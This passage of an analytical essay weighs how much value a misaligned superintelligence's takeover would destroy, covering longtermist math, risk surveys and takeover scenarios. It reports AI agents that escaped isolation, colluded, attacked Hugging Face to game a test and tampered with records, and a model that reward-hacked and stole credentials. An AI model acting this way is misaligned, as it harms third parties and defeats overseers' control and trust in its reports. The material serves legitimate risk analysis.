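Part of the disagreement is about what "good" means. The forum essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* defines a "Strong Utopia" as a future that realises at least 95% of its potential value, and one reader asked which definition of value to use. If value is whatever humans would want after long reflection, human descendants have a large head start over AIs, but if value is independent of human opinion, the descendants' advantage depends on how well human reflection tracks it.

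### Futures worse than an empty universe

A universe full of AIs could also contain so much suffering that an empty one would be better. In a conflict, one AI might create suffering minds to threaten another that cared about them. Suffering could also result from indifference. One reader of Christiano's essay, who co-wrote a paper on such risks, notes that animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides behaviour. A superintelligence might build worker machines that feel pain if that was the most efficient way to control them, and it might have no reason to sympathise. How many of them suffered would depend on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares think that efficient minds would not run on pleasure and pain. If so, AIs would be less likely to produce either suffering or happiness as a by-product.

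A goal that narrowly misses human values could be more dangerous than a completely alien one. An AI that wants titanium cubes has little reason to create creatures that can suffer, but one that wants as many living humans as possible, and doesn't care how they feel, might create enormous numbers of miserable people. An AI that cared only about humans could ignore the suffering of every other mind it made.

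These possibilities affect how much value would be lost in a takeover. If the average value of a human-run future is set at 100 and the value of an empty universe at 0, the loss is 100 minus the average value of the AI-run future.

| What the AIs would do | Average value | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave the universe without value | 0 | 100 |
| 60% chance of no value, 40% chance of half the human value | 20 | 80 |
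| Do as well as people | 100 | 0 |
| Do 50% better than people | 150 | −50 (a gain) |
| 60% chance of no value, 39% chance of half the human value, 1% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 | −80.5 | 180.5 |

The last two rows show that a takeover is a gain by this measure if AIs would do better on average than people, and that the loss exceeds the whole value of the human future if they would do worse on average than nothing. A 1% chance of disaster is enough to make the loss that large here, but only because I have set the disaster at a hundred times the size of the human future's value. People could cause such a disaster too. If they also had a 1% chance of doing so, the average value of their future would fall to −1, and the loss from a takeover would be 79.5, almost the same as in the second row. So the difference between the two chances matters, not the AIs' chance alone, and nobody has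 a good way to estimate it.

Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds, so we can't infer from it alone how bad he thinks failure would be. A 20% chance of failure followed by a worthless future would reduce the expected value by 20%, and so would a 40% chance followed by a future half as good as the human one.

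These figures all exclude the people alive at the time of a takeover. Barnett considers their deaths the main reason extinction caused by AI would be bad, and even a wonderful AI civilisation would not bring them back.

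## The case against letting cosmic stakes decide

Eight billion deaths would be a strong reason to fear a misaligned superintelligence even if there were nothing beyond the Solar System. Some philosophers think the size of the possible future should add much less to that reason than Bostrom and his successors suppose. They object that the future will probably be short, that nobody can foresee the effects of their actions a million years from now, that tiny chances of enormous value are a poor guide to action, or that extinction does not harm the people it prevents from existing.

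### High risk makes the future short

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the first objection in *High risk, low reward*. He grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, including that future lives count as much as present ones and that people should maximise expected value. He then asks how much the future is worth if the danger is as great as they say. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

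Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century this comes to 4v, and with a 1% risk to 99v. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

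fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether that risk is 20% or 1%. At 20%, the project makes survival 2 percentage points more likely and survival is worth 5v, while at 1% it makes survival only 0.1 points more likely but survival is worth 100v. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than a project that removed a trillionth of the risk.

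The pessimists' case is even weaker if we compare equal reductions in percentage points. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth v when the risk is 1%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

An obvious reply is that later centuries will be worth more than this one. A civilisation that expands at a steady speed in every direction fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Thorstad's formulas give these values for the project that removes a tenth of this century's risk:

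| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 10v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 1,990v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | about 594,000v |

Growth produces astronomical stakes only if extinction risk is already low, because the chance of survival shrinks exponentially while the settled volume grows much more slowly. Light takes about 1,000 centuries to cross the Milky Way. If the risk is 1% per century, humanity has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving that long. If it is 20%, the chance is about one in 10⁹⁷, which is too small for even Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds to offset.

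### The time of perils

Most people who worry about existential risk don't expect it to stay constant. They think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for the period after a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself and before it learns not to. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical stakes, provided the period is short and the later risk is very low. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

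fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first term is never more than v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. With two perilous centuries at 20% and a risk of 0.1% per century afterwards, S is 999v, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v. (The paper's prose has 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the perilous period lasts ten centuries, the same reduction is worth 2.8v, and with fifty it is back to 0.1v. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily to stay alive makes sense if the danger will last a weekend, but if it will last a year, you will almost certainly die anyway, and it makes more sense to enjoy the days you have.

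Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a short period of danger. Humanity might become wiser, for instance by acting as one. But if a government responsible for 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would care about only twenty times as many people, and for China or India the factor would be less than seven. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies might spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that the worst dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against natural disasters, but Ord puts that risk at only one in 10,000 per century.

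Aligned superintelligence is missing from this list. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because a proper answer would need more space than a paper allows. Besides stopping misaligned rivals, such a system might remove most of the other dangers, for example by detecting engineered pathogens before anyone released them.

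Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that a constant risk is the wrong model for superintelligence. An asteroid can strike in any century, so the danger adds up, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. Ten centuries with a 10% risk in each leave a 35% chance of survival, whereas a single 10% risk leaves 90%. Superintelligence might also be impossible, in which case it poses no risk.

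Rendall guesses that there is a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will make humanity's survival permanently secure. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries, with a 5% chance that it then falls to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth about 800v, or 8,000 times its value in the constant-risk model. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a similar reply to another of Thorstad's papers.

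Uncertainty about the risk has the same effect on a smaller scale. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which implies a less than 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is 0.01% or less. Anyone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving that long at about 18%.

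When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said it was just his subjective judgement. The risk might also fall only to 1% per century and stay there, which would make the safe future worth 99v. A guardian that made humanity secure would have to stay aligned for as long as people needed it, and Stone's argument about galactic settlement suggests that its job might get harder with time. Rendall also suggests in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that a few settlements might survive a misaligned AI by cutting off all communication. One reader replied that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years, so an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach the settlements too.

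Thorstad's result therefore does not refute the cosmic argument, but makes it depend on a forecast of lasting safety. People who think the present danger is high and the stakes are astronomical need some reason to believe that forecast, and the main candidate he does not examine is aligned superintelligence.

### Can anyone foresee effects so far ahead?

A long future is no guide to action if we can't tell how our actions will affect it. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting, expert predictions were not much better than chance five years out, and nobody has a good record of forecasting more than a century ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much this matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million.

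Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is to fund public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for that thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this figure is far too low, but uses it to test longtermism under unfavourable assumptions.

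The benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might appear that would have replaced humanity if it had died out. If r is now the expected number of such events per year, the chance that the benefit lasts until time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the money is then

EV = p ∫ [E + A·n(t)] e^(−rt) dt,

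where p is the change in the chance of survival, E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, A is the yearly value of each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. In Tarsney's main version, people start to settle the stars in the year 3022, expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and number 300 million per star.

| Events per year (r) | Value compared with public health | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
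|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 times | 10,000 years |
| 0.000135 | equal | 74,000 years |
| 0.00001 | 33,000 times | 1 million years |
| 0.000001 | 47 million times | 5.6 million years |

The break-even rate of 0.000135 per year equals a risk of about 1.3% per century. A permanent risk of 20% per century would be far above that rate, and 1% would be just below it. But Tarsney's rate applies only after the first thousand years, so the present century could be very dangerous without affecting his result.

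If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the break-even rate falls to 0.000000012 per year, or about one event every 80 million years. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone be higher than that. But this result depends heavily on the unfavourable assumptions. If spending $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future Solar System held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the break-even rate would be 0.006 per year.

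The last column of the table shows that at a rate of 0.00001, nearly all the value arrives within a million years. By then, settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have travelled 100,000 light years and still be mostly inside the Milky Way. Reducing existential risk would be a far better use of the money than public health, but almost none of its value would come from the billions of other galaxies.

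Preventing a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might have a longer-lasting effect than preventing an asteroid strike, because the AI would stop any other species from taking humanity's place. But it is harder to know which actions would prevent a takeover. Tarsney's calculation assumes that the money makes survival more likely, whereas a grant for AI safety could make things worse, for example by helping developers build more powerful systems sooner. The calculation also assumes that survival is better than extinction, which is doubtful if the future might contain enough suffering.

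### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Nobody knows the true value of r, so Tarsney argues that we should average over the possibilities rather than pick one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that r is 0.001, at which public health is the better choice, and a 1% chance that it is 0.000001. On average, reducing existential risk is about 470,000 times as good as public health, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance. If that chance were one in a million instead, reducing existential risk would still be 47 times as good.

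Tarsney considers a scenario in which each star runs 10²⁵ simulated minds instead of supporting 300 million people. The payoff is so large that assigning this scenario a one-in-a-billion chance can still multiply the expected value by about three million. He concludes that longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to let such probabilities override everything else.

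A funder might have to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and backing a project with one chance in 10¹⁵ of securing Bostrom's 10²³ biological lives. That chance is about the same as tossing fifty heads in a row. The project saves 100 million lives on average, so a funder who maximises expected value has to let the 1,000 people die, even though the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. A project with one chance in 10³⁰ of securing 10³⁸ simulated minds is exactly as good on average, so this funder would back even less likely projects if their claimed payoffs were large enough.

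But ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Suppose you would always give up 1% of your chance of winning in return for a prize a million times as large. After about 3,400 such trades, a near-certain win has become one chance in 10¹⁵. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse one of the trades, although each one looks excellent. (A ceiling on value would give you a reason to refuse, but has the problems that MacAskill and Assadi describe.) Small contributions also add up. If 10,000 people each reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, they would together reduce it by about one percentage point, but they would achieve nothing if each of them dismissed a one-in-a-million chance as too small to matter.

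People who fear superintelligence usually think that a catastrophe is quite likely and that a government or a large company could noticeably change its probability. The charge of fanaticism has little force against them, but more against a donor who prefers one speculative scheme to another only because the calculation for the first includes 10³⁸ minds.

### Whom would extinction harm?

Everything so far has assumed that it is good to create happy people. Many philosophers hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, 10²³ possible people will never exist, so on these views extinction takes nothing from them.

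Émile Torres, a philosopher who also opposes space settlement, applied theories of this kind to superintelligence in 2025. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which nobody would experience. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering or killed people against their will. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction would be bad. Further-loss views hold that being extinct would also be bad, because there would be no future happiness or because science, art and other shared projects would end unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, since it would end human suffering and the damage people do to nature, though most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

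If a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, the last person would die peacefully about 120 years later. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this, while someone with a further-loss view might consider it one of the worst things that could happen. If the AI instead killed everyone with drones and pathogens, both would be horrified, but only the second would think the empty future was worse than the killing. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, people with equivalence views would disagree about whether death harms someone who never notices it.

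Torres mostly favours an equivalence view and is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone, but still wants strong measures against any catastrophe that could. Such a catastrophe might involve a kind of suffering that others don't, because people in a disaster usually take comfort in the thought that the world will go on.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. On an equivalence view, the second war is worse only because it kills about 80 million more people. Many people share Parfit's intuition, but they may do so because they care about human culture, which could continue on one planet.

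Parfit also raised a problem for person-affecting views. Any major policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries the population will consist of entirely different people than it otherwise would have. Suppose a reckless policy leaves everyone in 2300 poor and ill, but with lives still worth living. None of them can say that the policy made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the policy was not bad for them, which is hard to believe. Most people also think it wrong to create a child who will only suffer. Defenders of these views then have to explain why suffering counts against creating someone but happiness doesn't count in favour.

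These arguments are good reasons to doubt the strict view, but they don't show that failing to create 10²³ happy people is as bad as killing that many. Someone could care a great deal about how well future people live but very little about how many there are.

### What the lives of present people can justify

The case for strong precautions doesn't depend on answering any of these questions. If a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 410 million, and reducing the chance to 4% would save 82 million lives on average. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

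The United States has about 340 million people, and its agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, reducing every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion. Thorstad's models don't undermine this reasoning, and he accepts that benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some work on existential risk.

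Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist case, because that case implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for very small reductions in risk. They would still let governments count whatever their citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

A weakness of the case from present lives is that it depends more heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance of AI killing everyone were one in 100 million, the expected number of deaths would be 82, and only the value of the future could justify large sacrifices. Anyone making this case must also count the benefits superintelligence might bring to people now alive, such as curing their diseases, because these affect how soon they should want it.

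The two grounds agree about the most dangerous projects but not about several other choices:

| Policy | Judged by present lives | Judged by cosmic stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the release of an AI with a 5% chance of killing everyone | Top priority | Top priority |
| Reduce a small risk of extinction by a further one in a billion | Saves about 8 lives on average | Worth an enormous cost |
| Build shelters from which a few thousand people could repopulate Earth | Low priority | High priority |
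| Agree on rules for settling other galaxies | Low priority | High priority |
| Let AIs have every other star if they keep humanity safe around the Sun | Acceptable | Loses nearly everything |

In a pandemic, shelters might save civilisation while hardly changing the number of deaths. They would be much less useful against a superintelligence trying to use the planet's matter.

The last row could matter if people ever had to bargain with AIs they couldn't defeat. A government that cared only about its living citizens might gladly accept a deal that left humanity only the Solar System. Someone who thought value grows with the number of settled stars would see the same deal as permanent disempowerment, and might prefer to risk everyone's life for a small chance of something better.

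## How far the cosmic argument depends on the argument about catastrophe on Earth

A misaligned superintelligence taking power and keeping it can worry both people who care only about those now alive and people who care mostly about distant galaxies. But a takeover doesn't guarantee the loss that either group fears, since the AI might let everyone on Earth live and might never launch a probe. The argument about catastrophe on Earth and the cosmic argument therefore each need additional premises.

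| Premise | Argument about deaths | Argument about cosmic loss | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Progress stalls, or governments prevent it |
| Its goals diverge from its makers' | Yes | Yes | Training produces goals they would endorse |
| Humans lose control of it permanently | Yes | Yes | It accepts correction, or people contain it |
| It kills most or all people | Yes | No | It cares slightly, and sparing us takes little |
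| It settles much of the reachable universe | No | Yes | Its wants are limited, or the journey is impossible |
| What it makes there is worth little | No | Yes | Its minds live well, or it tries to do good |
| Nobody else would have used those galaxies well | No | Yes | Aliens or a later species on Earth would have |
| Humanity would have used them well | No | Yes | People stay at home or waste the galaxies themselves |

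The cosmic argument doesn't require anyone to die. An AI that keeps people comfortable around one star can still waste all the others, so Redwood Research's estimate that a takeover would cause extinction only a quarter of the time hardly weakens the argument. The argument about catastrophe on Earth needs no premises about galaxies, so a reader who rejects them all still has reason to fear for people's lives. Both arguments fail if nobody builds a superintelligence, or if the one people build shares its makers' goals or stays under control.

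### An invented calculation

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the probabilities combine. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, a 50% chance that its goals then diverge from its makers', and a 50% chance that humans permanently lose control of it if they do. The chance of a takeover is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%.

Given a takeover, suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI settles much of the reachable universe, and a 75% chance that what it makes there is worth little. Suppose also a 50% chance that nobody else would have used those galaxies well, and a 50% chance that humanity would have. The chance of a cosmic loss through takeover is then

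0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%.

A takeover is nearly seven times as likely as the cosmic loss, but the cosmic loss is far larger. Bostrom's 10²³ biological people are about 12 trillion times as many as are alive today. If we add up lives, the cosmic loss matters more than the deaths on Earth unless the joint probability of the premises about galaxies, given a takeover, is below about one in 12 trillion. Here that probability is 15%. Lowering it to 1% wouldn't change the conclusion for someone who counts this way, and 15% won't persuade someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing.

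Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI with an open-ended goal is more likely both to seize power and to settle other galaxies, so AIs that take over are probably more expansionist than AIs in general. If only 20% of all possible superintelligences would expand, using that figure instead of the 80% for those that take over would wrongly reduce the combined probability from 3% to 0.75%.

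The calculation also treats "used well" as all or nothing. MacAskill thinks a surviving humanity would achieve perhaps 5% to 10% of what it could. If so, a takeover by an AI that made nothing of value would lose only that 5% to 10%. In some of the takeovers outside the 3%, the AI does better than people would have, so those count as gains.

Finally, the 3% figure leaves out everything people might waste while they remain in control. If they would use the galaxies well only half the time, then in this example they would avoid a takeover but still waste the galaxies in 40% of all cases.

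### Four ways for the outcomes to fall

| | Most of the universe's potential value is lost | Much of it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | An AI turns Earth and the galaxies into titanium cubes | An AI never leaves Earth and others settle the galaxies, or an AI fills the galaxies with good lives |
| Humans survive | An AI looks after people but wastes everything else | People keep control and use the galaxies well |

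An AI could kill everyone without ever leaving Earth. For example, a company might tell an AI to keep an online service running until a contract ends in 2060. The AI concludes that people are the main threat to the service and releases a pathogen that kills them all. It has no goals beyond 2060, so it lets its machines rust. Another species could still evolve on Earth and settle the galaxies, as it could after an asteroid strike.

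In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine GPT-7 building its successor by strange new methods and accidentally producing a GPT-8 that values consciousness and happiness. If GPT-8 then killed humanity to use our matter for happier minds, and those minds led rich and varied lives, the galaxies might be full of value even though GPT-8 had committed the worst crime in history.

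Forethought compares people who survive a takeover to giant pandas, which humans have chosen to conserve. An AI might protect the Solar System from asteroids and cure every disease in it, but use every other star to power factories that make something worthless, such as cubes. A permanent human dictatorship could also waste the universe's resources.

The future in which both Earth and cosmic-scale value are saved needs the most to go right. AI companies would have to build assistants that accept correction, governments would have to stop anyone from using them to seize power, and people would then have to settle the galaxies in a way that justified the effort.

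Some safety work would help prevent only one of the two losses, the deaths on Earth or the loss of the cosmic endowment. Training AIs to care slightly about human survival might save eight billion lives after a takeover but almost none of the endowment. Giving AIs broadly good values in case control fails might save much of the endowment without saving anyone on Earth.

### How likely people think a takeover is

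Surveys cover powerful AI, extinction, disempowerment and mass death, so they are relevant mainly to the premises that the two arguments share. The closest evidence on whether anyone will build a superintelligence is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A superintelligence would have to be much more capable than that. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median date if it does.

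*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question about takeover that researchers reuse most often. It comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) poses the same question to 241 language models. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk.

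The Forecasting Research Institute has two further sets of estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares the estimates of a worried group and a sceptical group, 22 people in all. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | What AI would cause | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
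| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Worried experts | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly skilled forecasters | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
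| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 10% |

Much of the spread comes from who answered. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had recommended memos that prioritised AI takeover. The language models' 241 answers are close together, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

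Even the question about disempowerment doesn't exactly match the shared premises. If terrorists killed everyone with a plague designed by an obedient AI, that would count as extinction caused by AI, but no superintelligence would have taken over and the galaxies would be untouched.

Estimates of deaths are an even poorer guide to the cosmic risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about 7.5 billion people to recover, while an AI could take power without killing anyone. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that making a new virus is like building with Lego without instructions, and would more likely fail than work. His objection applies to one way of killing everybody, and the difficulty of making a virus would not stop an AI that gained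 power through persuasion or economic control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, where a loss of over $100 billion is enough to count. The 272 experts who took part saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025 alone.

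Individual researchers have given some of the highest figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Claude's developer, Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

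Other estimates have different conditions or no deadline. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50%, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This warning is closer to the premise about control, but it isn't a numerical estimate.

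*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from near zero to near certainty, and warns that people use the word for extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe alike. An average of these estimates would therefore not give the probability of any one outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

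Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. She is right that nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction by running history many times. But before any catastrophe, we can examine parts of the argument, such as whether AIs pursue goals their makers would reject and whether people can stop them.

### What AI agents did in 2026

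In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments, and some tampered with the records of their actions.

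This is evidence for the premise about diverging goals, since OpenAI did not want its agents to pass by attacking another company. It also fits the prediction of instrumental convergence, because the agents sought information, access and allies to achieve a narrow aim.

The incident is also some evidence against the hope that several AIs would keep one another in check. The agents ran on more than one model, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. However, all of them came from one company and had similar goals. Superintelligences with conflicting plans for the galaxies would find it harder to reach an agreement.

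METR says that its investigation was missing some of the agents' communication, and that there was so much material that it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about causes, because researchers choose the training. In one described by Financial Express, Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. This suggests that rewarding one kind of cheating can lead to much broader misconduct, though the tests were only simulations.

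### Why developers rate the risk as very low

Anthropic's own ratings seem hard to reconcile with these events. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reported no new concerning alignment properties. It also said that Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, as posing "very low alignment risk". An earlier risk report explains what such ratings cover. Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 referred to the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excluded harm that people deliberately cause with the model.

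A rating of this kind and Hubinger's estimate can both be correct. A model might be too weak or too closely watched to start a catastrophe, while the same training methods could produce a far more dangerous model once capabilities grow. Hubinger says researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

The rating might also be too confident about present models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes beyond its evidence, because a model may notice that it is being tested and very similar models do some of the judging. The reviewer adds that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more advanced than an earlier one. If each model inherits its rating from another, an error in one assessment can affect several releases. The reviewer does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

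### What would test the remaining premises

We can infer little about a superintelligence's final goals from the misbehaviour of present AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have valued a passing score for its own sake, followed habits that training had rewarded, or imitated persistent hackers from human writing. Any of these would have produced much the same behaviour during the incident, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a superintelligence. An agent that wanted only to pass one test would have no reason to expand to another galaxy, unless it kept gathering resources to make sure that nobody ever revoked its pass.

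Better investigations could narrow this down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether a developer's planned fix would address the cause. The premises about goals and control would both become less likely if developers could predict such failures, remove them, and find that they stayed absent in much more capable models, and more likely if the failures kept returning in forms that were harder to detect.

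Nothing that AI systems have done so far tests the premises about galaxies. A modest experiment could give agents a task and leave them with spare computing power, money and time once they finished it. If they stopped, that would be slight evidence that their aims were limited. If they kept acquiring resources to make their success more secure, that would be slight evidence for expansion. However, agents that recognised the experiment might behave differently, and a superintelligence might not behave as they do.

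Whether an AI-run future would be worth little depends partly on which machines are conscious, so a well-supported theory of machine consciousness would help answer this. It would also help to find that AIs with different training reached the same moral views after long reflection and acted on them even when this meant sacrificing other goals. Neither result would establish how much value to place on the lives such AIs would create.

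Evidence about what others would have done with the galaxies has to come mostly from astronomy and biology, but we could at least watch how humans use the first great fortunes AI brings them. If they spent most of the new wealth on helping others, including any digital minds they created, we'd have more reason to think a human future would be worth protecting on a cosmic scale.

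## Whether a superintelligence would settle the universe, and whether others would

A misaligned superintelligence can waste distant galaxies only if its probes can get there and its goals give it a reason to send them. Humanity would lose less if other civilisations would have taken most of those galaxies anyway.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan to launch probes to every galaxy within reach, using a few hours of the Sun's energy output. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. They therefore treat self-copying machines and AI as available technology.

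The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun. Mercury supplies the material. Half its mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, and the mirrors could be far thinner. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, where other machines turn it into collectors within five years. The new collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up exponentially. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four.

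Each probe carries a replicator, which builds copies of itself on arrival. A cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, and point out that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns.

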